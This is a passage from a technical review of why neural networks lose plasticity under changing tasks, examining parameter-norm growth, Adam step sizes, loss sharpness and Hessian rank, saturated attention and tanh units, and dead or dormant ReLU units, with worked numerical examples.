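After a very large jump in the gradient, the first step is about 3.2 times its ordinary size. Steps peak at about 6.6 times their ordinary size on the 12th step and are still 3.2 times as large on the 100th. Norm growth depends on squared step lengths, so even a short run of large steps can add a lot to the norm. If the steps were perpendicular to the weights, the first 1,000 after the jump would add about five times as much to the squared norm as 1,000 ordinary steps. This is an upper estimate because real gradients shrink again as the network learns the new task.

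Such a burst caused the collapse that Lyle and colleagues saw in 2023 when they redrew MNIST labels for a network without normalization layers. They prevented it by lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 and adding 0.001 to $v_t$ under the square root. Lowering $\beta_2$ helps because both averages then cover the same number of steps, so even a huge jump in the gradient never pushes the step above its ordinary size.

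The jump in gradient norm is much smaller in some ordinary training. Ellis and colleagues measured gradients in a PPO agent playing Craftax-Classic, a survival game, where each new batch of experience changes the objective. The gradient norm rose by only about 29% after each change, then fell below its starting level. By the formula, a 29% jump makes steps at most 27% longer than usual. The remedy of bringing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ closer together has also had mixed results in reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) notes studies in which it reduced instability, but Ellis and colleagues found that equal values did no better than the defaults.

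Stale averages cannot be the only way that change does harm, because the language models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained declined despite optimizer resets. The 27-million-parameter model also declined when it was trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, but later. It took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the first probe, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one after another.

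### Growing targets in reinforcement learning

In value-based reinforcement learning methods such as DQN, the training targets depend partly on the network's own estimates of future reward. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, with future rewards discounted by 1% per step, has a target of 100. The targets therefore rise as the agent improves. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), whose survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the four proposed routes, suggest that these rising targets could make the norm grow quickly. These agents usually minimise squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the error, so a network that lags far behind its targets receives large gradients.

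The argument fits plain gradient descent better than Adam, which cancels out any steady increase in gradient size. Larger errors lengthen Adam's steps only while the errors are rising faster than $v_t$ can adjust. In a network without normalization layers, the parameter norm can also grow because larger weights are one way to produce the larger outputs the network needs. Lyle and colleagues showed that large targets can damage plasticity even when they stay fixed, using targets with a large mean.

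Lyle and colleagues report substantial norm growth in Rainbow, an extension of DQN, when it plays Atari games. To imitate the effect of that growth, they lowered the learning rate about 60-fold over training, a cut they describe as roughly proportional to the average growth across games. These networks had layer normalization before almost every nonlinearity, so increasing the norm of most of their weights could not make the outputs larger. The accumulated length of the update steps is therefore a likelier explanation for the norm growth than the size of the targets.

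Targets can also grow because the agent's value estimates grow out of control, even if the agent plays no better. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks and tracked the agents' largest value estimates. In the hardest noisy settings, runaway estimates were a more important cause of failure than gradual plasticity loss. A growing norm in a failing agent may therefore be a sign of runaway estimates, which are a separate problem from plasticity loss.

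### Layers grow at different rates

The growth law applies to each scale-invariant layer separately, and layers take steps of different lengths. Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so a layer's step length grows with the square root of its number of weights. A layer connecting 512 units to 512 others has about 262,000 weights, while one connecting 512 units to 10 outputs has 5,120. The larger layer's step is about seven times as long.

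Lyle and colleagues showed uneven growth across layers in *Disentangling the Causes*, using a small fully connected network and a very simple task. They fixed random inputs and targets, then shifted all the targets up and down together by $\sin(t/20)$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far, so one full cycle took about 126 steps. The norms of the input, hidden and output layers followed markedly different paths. Networks with uneven growth sometimes had trouble learning a new task afterwards, but the experiment does not show that the unevenness was the cause.

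Uneven growth could matter because it upsets the balance of a good initialization, in which an update to each layer has a similar effect on the output. Without normalization layers, growth in one layer changes the gradients of the others. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 multiplies the output's gradient with respect to every other layer by 10. A normalization layer at the end of the network removes this link, but each layer's own norm still affects how fast its weights change direction.

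### The norm as a by-product

The large steps after a task switch could both increase the parameter norm and damage the units. Norm growth would then be correlated with loss of plasticity without causing it.

Lyle and colleagues traced how this damage happens in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on one set of random MNIST labels and then another. After the labels change, the network is confidently wrong, and the loss falls quickly if its scores shrink. The gradients shrink the hidden units' outputs, and for many units they lower the pre-activation on every input at once. Stale averages in Adam make the steps so long that a unit's pre-activations can all become negative within a few steps, which kills the unit. Resetting Adam before the second task roughly halved the number of dead units. The rest still died, so large gradients after a switch can do damage even without stale averages.

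Changing the optimizer cannot isolate the effect of the norm, because shorter steps after a task switch would prevent both norm growth and dead units. Shrinking the weights directly is a better test because it does not revive dead units. For example, halving a dead unit's weights and bias turns pre-activations of −4 and −1 into −2 and −0.5, which are still negative. So if a network learns well again after its weights are shrunk and nothing else is changed, the norm was causing at least some of the harm.

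## Does a growing parameter norm make the loss landscape sharper?

Larger weights tend to make the loss surface sharper in a network without normalization layers, whereas growth in the weights that feed a normalization layer makes it flatter. Short calculations show both effects, but it is much less certain that extra sharpness causes the slower learning on new tasks.

A network with two weights is enough to see the effect. Let its output be $f = ab$ and its target be 1, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Every pair of weights with $ab = 1$ fits the target exactly, and at any such pair the Hessian is

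$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. The 0 belongs to the direction along the curve $ab = 1$, where the loss doesn't change. The other is the sharpness, which equals the squared parameter norm.

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but the sharpness is 2 at the first pair and about 100 at the second. Gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness, so the learning rate must be below 1 for the first pair and below about 0.02 for the second.

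If the target then changes to 2, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), and the output rises to 1.21 and continues towards 2. From (10, 0.1), the output jumps to 11, then to about −71, and training diverges. With a learning rate of 0.01, the large weights reach an output of 2.0002 in one step, while the small weights reach only 1.02. Large weights therefore don't slow learning here with a suitable learning rate, but they narrow the range of learning rates that work. A network that keeps its original learning rate while its weights grow can end up outside that range.

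### Deeper networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. ReLU networks without biases or normalization layers have this property. Differentiating $f(c\theta) = c^L f(\theta)$ with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla f(c\theta) = c^{L-1}\,\nabla f(\theta),$$

so the gradients of the output grow by a factor of $c^{L-1}$.

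The Hessian of the loss is the sum of two parts. The Gauss-Newton part averages $J^\top C J$ over the training examples, where $J$ holds the gradients of the network's outputs and $C$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. The other part depends on how the outputs curve as the weights change. With squared error, $C$ is constant, so multiplying every weight in an $L$-layer network by $c$ multiplies the Gauss-Newton part by $c^{2L-2}$. For example, doubling every weight in a four-layer network makes its output gradients 8 times as large and the Gauss-Newton part 64 times as large.

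With cross-entropy, growing weights can instead flatten the loss on a task that the network has already memorised, because $C$ shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, $C$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This is 0.25 when the network is undecided and only 0.0003 at a margin of 8. In the four-layer network, making every weight 19% larger doubles a margin of 2 to 4. The squared gradients grow by a factor of 2.8, but $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.105 to 0.018, so the curvature roughly halves.

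The curvature is equally low when the network is confidently wrong, which happens just after the labels change. It rises once the network starts to correct its predictions and they become uncertain for a time, and larger weights then make it much higher than in a fresh network. Sharpness under cross-entropy therefore depends heavily on when in a task it is measured.

### Networks with normalization layers

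If the loss $f$ is scale-invariant in the weights $w$, then $f(cw) = f(w)$ for any $c > 0$, and differentiating twice shows that the Hessian at $cw$ is the Hessian at $w$ divided by $c^2$. Making the weights ten times as large therefore reduces the sharpness by a factor of 100 and allows a learning rate 100 times as large. If the learning rate stays the same, the direction of the weights changes more slowly.

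Raw sharpness can therefore fall in such a network simply because its weights have grown. One way to avoid this is to rescale the weights to norm 1 before measuring sharpness. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) calls the result normalized sharpness, which equals the raw sharpness multiplied by the squared norm of the original weights.

The output layer usually comes after the last normalization layer, so it is not scale-invariant. If its weights double, the gradients of all the layers below double, and with squared error their part of the Gauss-Newton matrix quadruples. Growth in most of a network's layers can therefore flatten the loss while growth in the last layer sharpens it, and we can't tell from the total parameter norm which effect is larger.

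### Training at the stability limit

The limit of 2 divided by the learning rate comes from a standard result called the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds $\ell$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by at least

$$\frac{\eta(2 - \eta \ell)}{2}\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2,$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss. With a sharpness of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the guaranteed drop is 0.005 times the squared gradient. At a learning rate of 0.02 the guarantee is gone.

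Neural networks often train at this limit without diverging. Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.02, using the whole training set at each step. The sharpness rose for about 2,200 steps until it reached the limit of 2/0.02 = 100, then stayed close to it while the loss kept falling, though unevenly.

They explain this with a feedback loop. Let $x_t$ be how far the weights have overshot along the direction of greatest curvature, and let $y_t$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form,

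$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta x_t^2}{2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness and $\beta$ is the strength of the correction. When the sharpness is above the limit, the weights swing from side to side along that direction, a little further each time. Once the swings are wide enough, the $\beta$ term outweighs $\alpha$ and the sharpness falls. The swings then die down and the cycle starts again.

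The two-weight network behaves this way too. With initial weights of (10, 0.1), a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.03, which is above the limit of 0.02, the output swings between positive and negative values, reaching 28 and then −27, before it settles towards 2. By then, gradient descent alone has reduced the squared norm from 100 to about 8. Training diverges if the learning rate is more than about twice this limit, which is why the same weights diverged at a learning rate of 0.1.

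Self-stabilization weakens the case that sharpness causes slow learning. In the analysis by Damian and colleagues, a network whose sharpness is at the limit still makes normal progress in nearly all directions, and larger learning rates still speed up training. Their evidence comes from full-batch training on one fixed task, mostly with squared error. They also found the behaviour much more chaotic when several eigenvalues exceeded the limit at once. A sudden task change is a harsher disturbance than the slow rise in sharpness they studied.

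It also means that sharpness partly reflects the learning rate. A network that trains at the limit has a sharpness near 100 with a learning rate of 0.02 and near 200 with a learning rate of 0.01, whatever its norm. Experimenters can attribute a difference in sharpness to the norm only if the networks used the same learning rate.

### The last layer

Li, Wang and Li (2022) connected sharpness to the norm of the last layer in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*. They trained two-layer linear networks, deeper fully connected networks and an 18-layer residual network by full-batch gradient descent on squared error. In all of them, the last-layer norm and the sharpness rose and fell together most of the time. In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues credit Damian and colleagues with this connection, although Damian and colleagues attribute it to Li and colleagues.

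Their explanation uses a scaled version of the eNTK, whose largest eigenvalue is almost the same as the Hessian's. This matrix is the sum of a part from the output layer's weights and a part from all the other weights. The part from the other weights was much larger in their experiments, and it grows with the square of the output layer's weights. In the two-weight network, if the output weight is $a = 10$ and the other weight is $b = 0.1$, this part is $a^2 = 100$ and the output layer's part is $b^2 = 0.01$.

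Li and colleagues also derived when the output layer grows. Let $A$ be its weights, $F$ the network's outputs on $n$ examples, and $D$ the outputs minus their targets. For very small steps,

$$\frac{d\|A\|^2}{dt} = -\frac{4}{n}\,D^\top F.$$

With one example and a target of 1, an output of 0.5 makes $D^\top F$ equal to −0.25, so the output layer grows. An output of 1.5 makes it 0.75, so the layer shrinks. As long as the outputs fall short of their targets, the layer keeps growing and the loss keeps getting sharper. The large regression targets of reinforcement learning could make the loss sharper in this way, although Li and colleagues did not study changing targets.

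### Sharpness when tasks change

The survey's evidence that norm growth sharpens the loss comes from the 15-million-step random-label experiment of Lyle and colleagues (2024), in which the parameter norm tended to correlate with the sharpness. They did not change the norm independently, so this correlation is no better evidence of a cause than the correlation between the norm and lost plasticity. The scaling laws also predict that the norm and the sharpness are related differently in the different architectures Lyle and colleagues tested. In networks with normalization layers, growth in the normalized layers should have lowered the sharpness, so any rise must have come from the output layer or from changes in the features.

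In 2023, Lyle and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to test whether training itself sharpens the loss landscape or whether any movement away from a good initialization does. They made two copies of a freshly initialized network. They trained one on a changing objective with a gradient-based optimizer and moved the other in random steps, each as long as the corresponding optimizer step. The network presumably had no normalization layers, since the paper adds them only later, as a remedy.

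They measured the Hessian of a probe loss that trains the network to shift each of its current outputs by a random amount, because the Hessian of the training loss would differ between the copies for trivial reasons. The largest eigenvalue rose in both copies, but the extreme eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained one. Unlike the random-walk copy, the trained copy also developed gradients that pointed in opposing directions for different inputs, so lowering the loss on one input raised it on another.

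The random walk gives some support to the norm hypothesis. In a space with many dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to the weight vector, so it increases the norm. The scaling laws then predict a rise in sharpness even though the network learns nothing. The gap between the trained copy and the random-walk copy needs a further explanation. The trained copy's norm may have grown more, because optimizer steps in the same direction add up and the experiment matched the lengths of the steps but not the norms.

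Training may also concentrate the norm growth in a few directions. A 100 × 100 weight matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 can scale its inputs by a factor of 1 in every direction, or by a factor of 10 in one direction and 0 in all others. If this matrix is the output layer, the curvature with respect to the earlier layers' weights can be 100 times as high in the second case, so two networks with equal norms can differ greatly in sharpness.

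The probe tasks in the same paper showed optimization problems more directly. As a DQN agent trained, its loss curves on new tasks became shallower and more erratic. Sometimes a gradient step even increased the loss on the batch used to compute it, which suggests that the step was too long for the local curvature. Adding layer normalization to a standard agent also improved its scores across a benchmark of 57 Atari games. In many of the games with large gains, the original agent had a badly conditioned Hessian or degenerate gradients. Lyle and colleagues caution that the improvement may not have come from better plasticity.

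### Does lowering the sharpness help?

There is good evidence from single-task training that high sharpness can slow learning. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) compared image networks with high and low curvature at different batch sizes. In the low-curvature network, the best learning rate rose almost in proportion to the batch size, and training needed correspondingly fewer steps. In the high-curvature network, the best learning rate stayed at the largest value that did not cause divergence, and larger batches hardly helped. Careful initialization, normalization and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training all allowed higher learning rates by reducing sharpness.

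Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, tested whether the same holds for loss of plasticity. They trained small ReLU networks without normalization layers on 100 permuted versions of MNIST, and separately on all 45 pairs of digits. They compared stochastic gradient descent with two methods that favour flat regions. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights, and the other method penalizes the length of the gradient.

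Neither SAM nor the gradient penalty had a clear benefit. On permuted MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy fell by about 0.03 percentage points per task with ordinary training and by 0.42 points with SAM, or roughly 40 points over the sequence for SAM. SAM's accuracy fell even faster on the digit pairs, by 0.61 points per task, or about 27 points over all 45. With a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was nearly stable for all the methods. Accuracy with the gradient penalty stayed close to that of ordinary training throughout.

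This is weak evidence against the sharpness hypothesis, because the ordinary network lost so little accuracy that there was almost no decline to prevent. Koster and Kukla also reported only accuracy, so it is unclear whether their methods lowered the sharpness. Even if they did, both methods flatten the loss landscape of the current task, while plasticity depends on the landscape of the next one.

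Lyle and colleagues (2024) tried similar remedies in networks that did lose plasticity, all of which had layer normalization but no L2 penalty. The remedies included a penalty on the squared length of the gradient and Shampoo, an optimizer that uses estimates of curvature to rescale its steps. Some improved performance late in training on some tasks, but none consistently beat the simpler combination of layer normalization and an L2 penalty. That combination limits the norm directly, so it may work for reasons unrelated to sharpness.

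*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* describes two networks that are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Both used Leaky ReLU, with different settings, and trained with Adam on 40 random-label MNIST tasks. Their weight norms grew by similar amounts and sharpness rose in both, but only one suffered a catastrophic loss of trainability, a difference that neither the norm nor the sharpness can predict.

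Part of the reason may be that the limit of $2/\eta$ applies to plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step, so the relevant quantity is the sharpness after the same rescaling. If a larger norm makes both the gradients and the curvature larger, Adam cancels some of the effect. The paper therefore tracks the rescaled sharpness, and argues that its fluctuations matter more than its level. It defines volatility as the variance of the rescaled sharpness over recent steps, divided by its mean. If the sharpness averages 10, a standard deviation of 1 gives a volatility of 0.1, and a standard deviation of 10 gives a volatility of 10. In the second case, a learning rate that is safe at the average sharpness is often too high.

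In networks with an L2 penalty, volatility rose before accuracy collapsed. But a controller that adjusted the learning rate using volatility alone improved those networks only slightly. After the first few tasks, networks with another regularizer did worse with this controller than without one. A controller that also accounted for gradient noise worked much better. Unstable curvature is probably only part of the problem, even in these small networks.

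### Curvature that vanishes

Lewandowski and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that the loss surface becomes flat in too many directions. They object that sharpness describes only the most curved direction. They measured the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task, when the network has to begin learning again. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that together make up more than 99% of the total.

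The full Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimated its rank from the gradients of individual examples. On a problem small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the estimate was accurate for the first few tasks, when most of the plasticity loss occurred, and followed the general trend later. They then tracked the rank on permuted MNIST, random-label MNIST, random-label CIFAR-10 and a sequence of 500 ImageNet class pairs. The rank fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed fairly constant when they did not. An 18-layer network with batch normalization also lost both Hessian rank and plasticity, so the pattern is not confined to networks without normalization layers. They left open what makes the rank fall.

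*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) looked at the whole range of eigenvalues. On the ImageNet sequence, an ordinarily trained network had many clearly positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300, most had collapsed towards zero, leaving a few isolated large ones. The collapse came before the network failed to learn.

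They also worked out why small eigenvalues prevent learning within a fixed budget. Suppose that a network's outputs respond linearly to its weights, and that it trains on squared error. Its errors can then be split into components along the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so after $K$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$ is left. For the component to shrink to a fraction $\gamma$ of its original size, the eigenvalue must be at least

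$$\epsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^{1/K}}{\eta} \approx \frac{-\ln \gamma}{\eta K}.$$

Prakash and colleagues call directions above this threshold "fast." If a new task requires large changes in slow directions, the network cannot learn it in time.

### A sharp landscape with few useful directions

High sharpness and a falling Hessian rank can easily occur together. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and the threshold between fast and slow directions depends on the learning rate. Suppose a network has 1,000 steps to reduce each component of its error a thousandfold, and its learning rate is 1 divided by the sharpness, safely below the stability limit. With a sharpness of 100, the learning rate is 0.01 and the threshold is about 0.7. With a sharpness of 10,000, the learning rate is 0.0001 and the threshold is about 69. A direction with an eigenvalue of 10 is fast in the first case and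 slow in the second, even though its curvature is unchanged.

The table below applies this to a loss surface with five directions. The old learning rate is 0.01, and the adjusted rate is 1 divided by the new sharpness.

| Loss surface | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Fast directions, old learning rate | Fast directions, adjusted learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100; 10; 5; 2; 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
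| All eigenvalues grow | 10,000; 1,000; 500; 200; 100 | 4 | Training diverges | 5 |
| Only the largest grows | 10,000; 10; 5; 2; 1 | 1 | Training diverges | 1 |
| All but the largest shrink | 100; 0.1; 0.05; 0.02; 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only the largest eigenvalue grows, the effective rank drops from 4 to 1 because that eigenvalue makes up more than 99% of the total. The surface in the last row is the same one divided by 100, so gradient descent behaves identically on both with suitable learning rates. In this sense, growth in the largest eigenvalue is the same problem as the other eigenvalues shrinking toward zero.

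Multiplying every weight in a homogeneous network by the same positive number scales all the eigenvalues of the curvature by a common factor, at least for the Gauss-Newton part under squared error. The sharpness can rise a hundredfold without the network losing any useful directions, and a smaller learning rate fully compensates for the increase. Norm growth does lasting harm through curvature only if it is uneven, for example if it stretches one direction or one layer much more than the others.

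On the ImageNet sequence, Prakash and colleagues counted the eigenvalues above a fixed value of 0.03. Networks with a smaller share of such eigenvalues at the start of a task ended it with lower accuracy. A larger top eigenvalue cannot reduce that count, so in the collapse they observed, the other eigenvalues must also have shrunk.

Growing weights may explain the result of one experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They trained a simplified ReLU network on permuted MNIST, fixing the output layer and which units were active for each input. Only the incoming weights could change, and the output gradients did not depend on them. The matrix built from those gradients kept roughly the same rank over the run. When they included the factor $C$, which measures how strongly the cross-entropy loss curves, the rank fell along with training accuracy. In this network $C$ can change only through the outputs,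 and it shrinks when the outputs become confident. Weights that grow from task to task would make the network confident even about images it has never seen, which would flatten the loss in most directions at the start of a task. Prakash and colleagues did not test this by changing the norm.

Their remedy combines an L2 penalty with a term that keeps the features varied, and it preserved plasticity and a broad range of eigenvalues on all four benchmarks. The feature term alone failed on every benchmark, while the L2 penalty alone worked on most. They suggest that the L2 penalty helps by adding a positive constant to every eigenvalue. That can't be the whole explanation, because the added curvature comes from the penalty itself, which pulls the weights towards zero but does not help the network fit new labels. Lewandowski and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the Hessian without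 the penalty, and still found that regularization tended to preserve its rank.

Prakash and colleagues describe their evidence that the collapse causes loss of plasticity as empirical. A high Hessian rank also does not guarantee that a network can learn. In the random-label MNIST experiments of *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, a network with an L2 penalty kept a high Hessian rank while its accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Another network, whose regularizer kept each layer's weight distribution close to the initial one, had a similarly stable rank but stayed at about 65% accuracy.

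## Does a growing parameter norm saturate units?

Larger weights can saturate units whose activation functions level off, such as tanh units, and the softmax in an attention head. Weight growth alone cannot kill a ReLU unit, because the unit is active whenever its pre-activation is positive, and scaling does not change the sign. Many ReLU units do die when tasks change, but mostly for other reasons.

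A tanh unit with a pre-activation of 1 has a slope of 0.42. Tripling its weights and bias raises the pre-activation to 3, where the slope is 0.0099, and at 5 the slope is only 0.00018. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient for the unit's weights by this slope, and the slope also scales how much a change in the pre-activation changes the unit's output. With plain gradient descent, one step therefore changes the output about 1,800 times less at a pre-activation of 3 than at 1. Adam enlarges steps when gradients are small, which removes most of the effect of the smaller gradient, but the output still changes about 43 times less.

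*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* tested the effect of scale directly by multiplying all of a network's pre-activations by a factor between 0.25 and 2 every ten epochs (passes through the data), then undoing the change one epoch later. This is equivalent to rescaling every unit's incoming weights and bias. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units, which flatten at both extremes, failed to desaturate in 49.8% of runs, compared with 13.3% for Leaky ReLU and its close relatives. ReLU networks also recovered poorly, probably because of the epoch of training at the wrong scale, since rescaling alone doesn't change which inputs activate a ReLU unit.

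Saturated tanh units have also stopped reinforcement-learning agents from learning. Klein and colleagues describe an analysis of DrQ-v2, an agent that learns control tasks from images and uses tanh to keep its actions between −1 and 1. In most of the runs examined, the tanh outputs had saturated, and the agents could not leave that state. Normalizing the inputs to the last layer improved performance.

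### Attention heads

An attention head lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position, then takes the dot product of the query with each key. A softmax turns these dot products, called attention logits, into weights that add up to 1. With two positions, the weight $p$ on one of them changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ as the gap between the logits changes. That rate is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so a head with very large gaps between its logits barely responds to small changes in its queries and keys.

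Attention logits grow faster than the weights, because each logit is a product of a query and a key. If the query and key matrices both become 3.2 times as large, the logits become about ten times as large. The layer normalization in a standard transformer doesn't prevent this, since it usually rescales the inputs to the two matrices and not the queries and keys they produce.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* that if all the weights keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches a saturated version of itself, in which each attention head puts all its attention on the highest-scoring position or splits it evenly between ties. In 104 copies saved during the training of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, the parameter norm grew with the square root of the number of training steps.

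Merrill and colleagues measured saturation by multiplying all of a model's weights by 1,000 and comparing its internal representations before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for pretrained T5 and XLNet, 0.65 for pretrained RoBERTa, and close to 0 for randomly initialised models other than T5. Smaller transformers with 38 million parameters reached 1.00. They did not treat saturation as damage. The saturated heads in the smaller models mostly attended to one position or averaged over all of them, and both operations are useful.

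Saturation becomes a practical problem in large models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand steps because huge logits had concentrated almost all the attention on single positions. Normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them prevented the divergence. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced the problem in small transformers by raising the learning rate. The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned. They hypothesized that this growth came from the logits' quadratic dependence on the weights. With normalized queries and keys, they could train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3.

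More recent work finds the same pattern. *QUEST* (2026) found that the largest logits in an image transformer rose rapidly as the query and key norms rose. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists other remedies, such as capping the logits or clipping the weights, and proposes separate learning rates for different parameters. Normalization alone may not be enough. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables, found that attention scales could still grow without limit when the normalization of queries and keys included learned scaling factors. The loss stayed nearly constant during this growth, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. The released model omits these scaling factors.

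These results show that growing weights can saturate attention heads, but they are weak evidence about plasticity. When training failed, it was usually because the loss diverged on one fixed task, whereas the saturation hypothesis predicts slow learning on a new task. A head may also need to concentrate its attention to function, and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* suggests this is one reason attention scales grow even in stable runs.

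Saturation in a classifier's output softmax produces a burst of learning instead of blocking it, because the loss jumps after a task switch and a confidently wrong network gets a large gradient. Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that such a loss spike hurt some DQN agents trained with a classification loss. They fixed it with label smoothing, which mixes each target with a uniform distribution so that extreme confidence no longer reduces the loss.

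### Why scaling cannot kill a ReLU unit

Suppose a ReLU unit has pre-activations of −3, −1 and 2 on three inputs. Multiplying its weights and bias by 10 gives −30, −10 and 20. The unit is still active on the third input only, and its slope there is still 1. In general, for any $c > 0$,

$$\max(0,\, c(w \cdot x + b)) = c\,\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b).$$

Scaling multiplies the unit's output but never changes which inputs activate it.

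The argument extends to a whole network if the network has no biases. In their 2024 paper on effective learning rates, Lyle and colleagues similarly prove that adding normalization layers to a fully connected ReLU network and rescaling its weights leaves each unit active on the same inputs as before.

If a network has biases, growth in an earlier layer can switch a unit off. Suppose a unit has a weight of −1 and a bias of 1.5 and receives an input of 1, so its pre-activation is 0.5. If every weight and bias in both layers doubles, its input becomes 2 and its pre-activation becomes $-2 \times 2 + 3 = -1$. A unit could die this way, but growth could equally revive one.

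Larger weights can even protect a ReLU unit from dying. If its pre-activations range from −1 to 2, a step that lowers them all by 3 kills it. With weights and bias twice as large, the range is −2 to 4, and the same step leaves the unit active on some inputs. But a dead unit with larger weights has pre-activations further below zero, so it needs a larger step to recover. Scaling the weights and bias together therefore affects how easily a unit dies or recovers, but cannot by itself cause either.

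### Erasing old labels and learning new ones

ReLU units die because training moves their pre-activations below zero, not because it scales them up. In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues divide what happens after the labels change into two phases.

Adam's oversized steps kill units during the erasing phase. In this phase, the network loses its confidence in the old labels mostly by shrinking its hidden units' outputs rather than its output layer's weights. For a ReLU unit, this means lowering the positive pre-activations, because the negative ones already give zero. In some units, the gradient instead raised the pre-activation on every input, which could linearise them.

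In the disentangling phase, the network learns the new labels. Different inputs now need different corrections, so the gradients become more varied. Some units begin to respond to only part of the data again, provided enough other units are still active.

Linearised units, which Lyle and colleagues call zombie units, are harder to notice than dead ones because gradients pass through them normally. In one experiment they replaced every weight in a freshly initialised network with its absolute value, which made every unit in the second layer linear. The network made no progress on a small set of MNIST digits in 2,000 steps. Taking absolute values doesn't change the parameter norm, so the network that couldn't learn started with the same norm as the ordinary one. However, the change also made all the weights positive, which could have slowed learning in other ways.

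### Dormant units

A ReLU unit that fires weakly on a few inputs is not dead, but it may be nearly useless. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score each unit by its average activity relative to its layer. For unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units, with output $h_i(x)$ on input $x$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}.$$

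A unit is $\tau$-dormant if its score is at most $\tau$. In a layer of four units with average activities of 1.98, 1, 1 and 0.02, the layer average is 1, so the last unit scores 0.02 and is dormant at $\tau = 0.1$ but not at $\tau = 0$. Scaling up a whole ReLU layer multiplies each unit's activity and the layer average by the same factor, so the scores do not change.

A saturated tanh unit is not dormant, because its output is close to 1 or −1. The different kinds of impaired unit therefore respond differently to growth in their own weights:

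| Kind of unit | Condition | Gradient to its incoming weights | Can scaling up its own weights and bias cause this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated tanh | Pre-activations far from zero | Almost none | Yes |
| Dead ReLU | Negative pre-activation on every input | None | No |
| Dormant ReLU | Little activity compared with the rest of its layer | None or some | No, this raises its score |
| Linearised ReLU | Positive pre-activation on every input | Normal | No |

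Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN agents learned Atari games. To find out why, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. The number also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but not if the training targets were fixed too. Changing targets were therefore the main cause, and the rise did not require changing inputs.

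Dormant units seem to matter for future learning but not for current performance. Removing them did not affect the agents' scores. But an agent with many dormant units could not learn to imitate a better agent and got worse as it trained, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. Periodically resetting the dormant units with ReDo improved scores, especially when the agent made many updates per new observation. ReDo gives each dormant unit new incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This also removes weights that may have grown large, so the gains cannot show that dormancy alone was the problem. Networks without ReLU had only slightly fewer dormant units.

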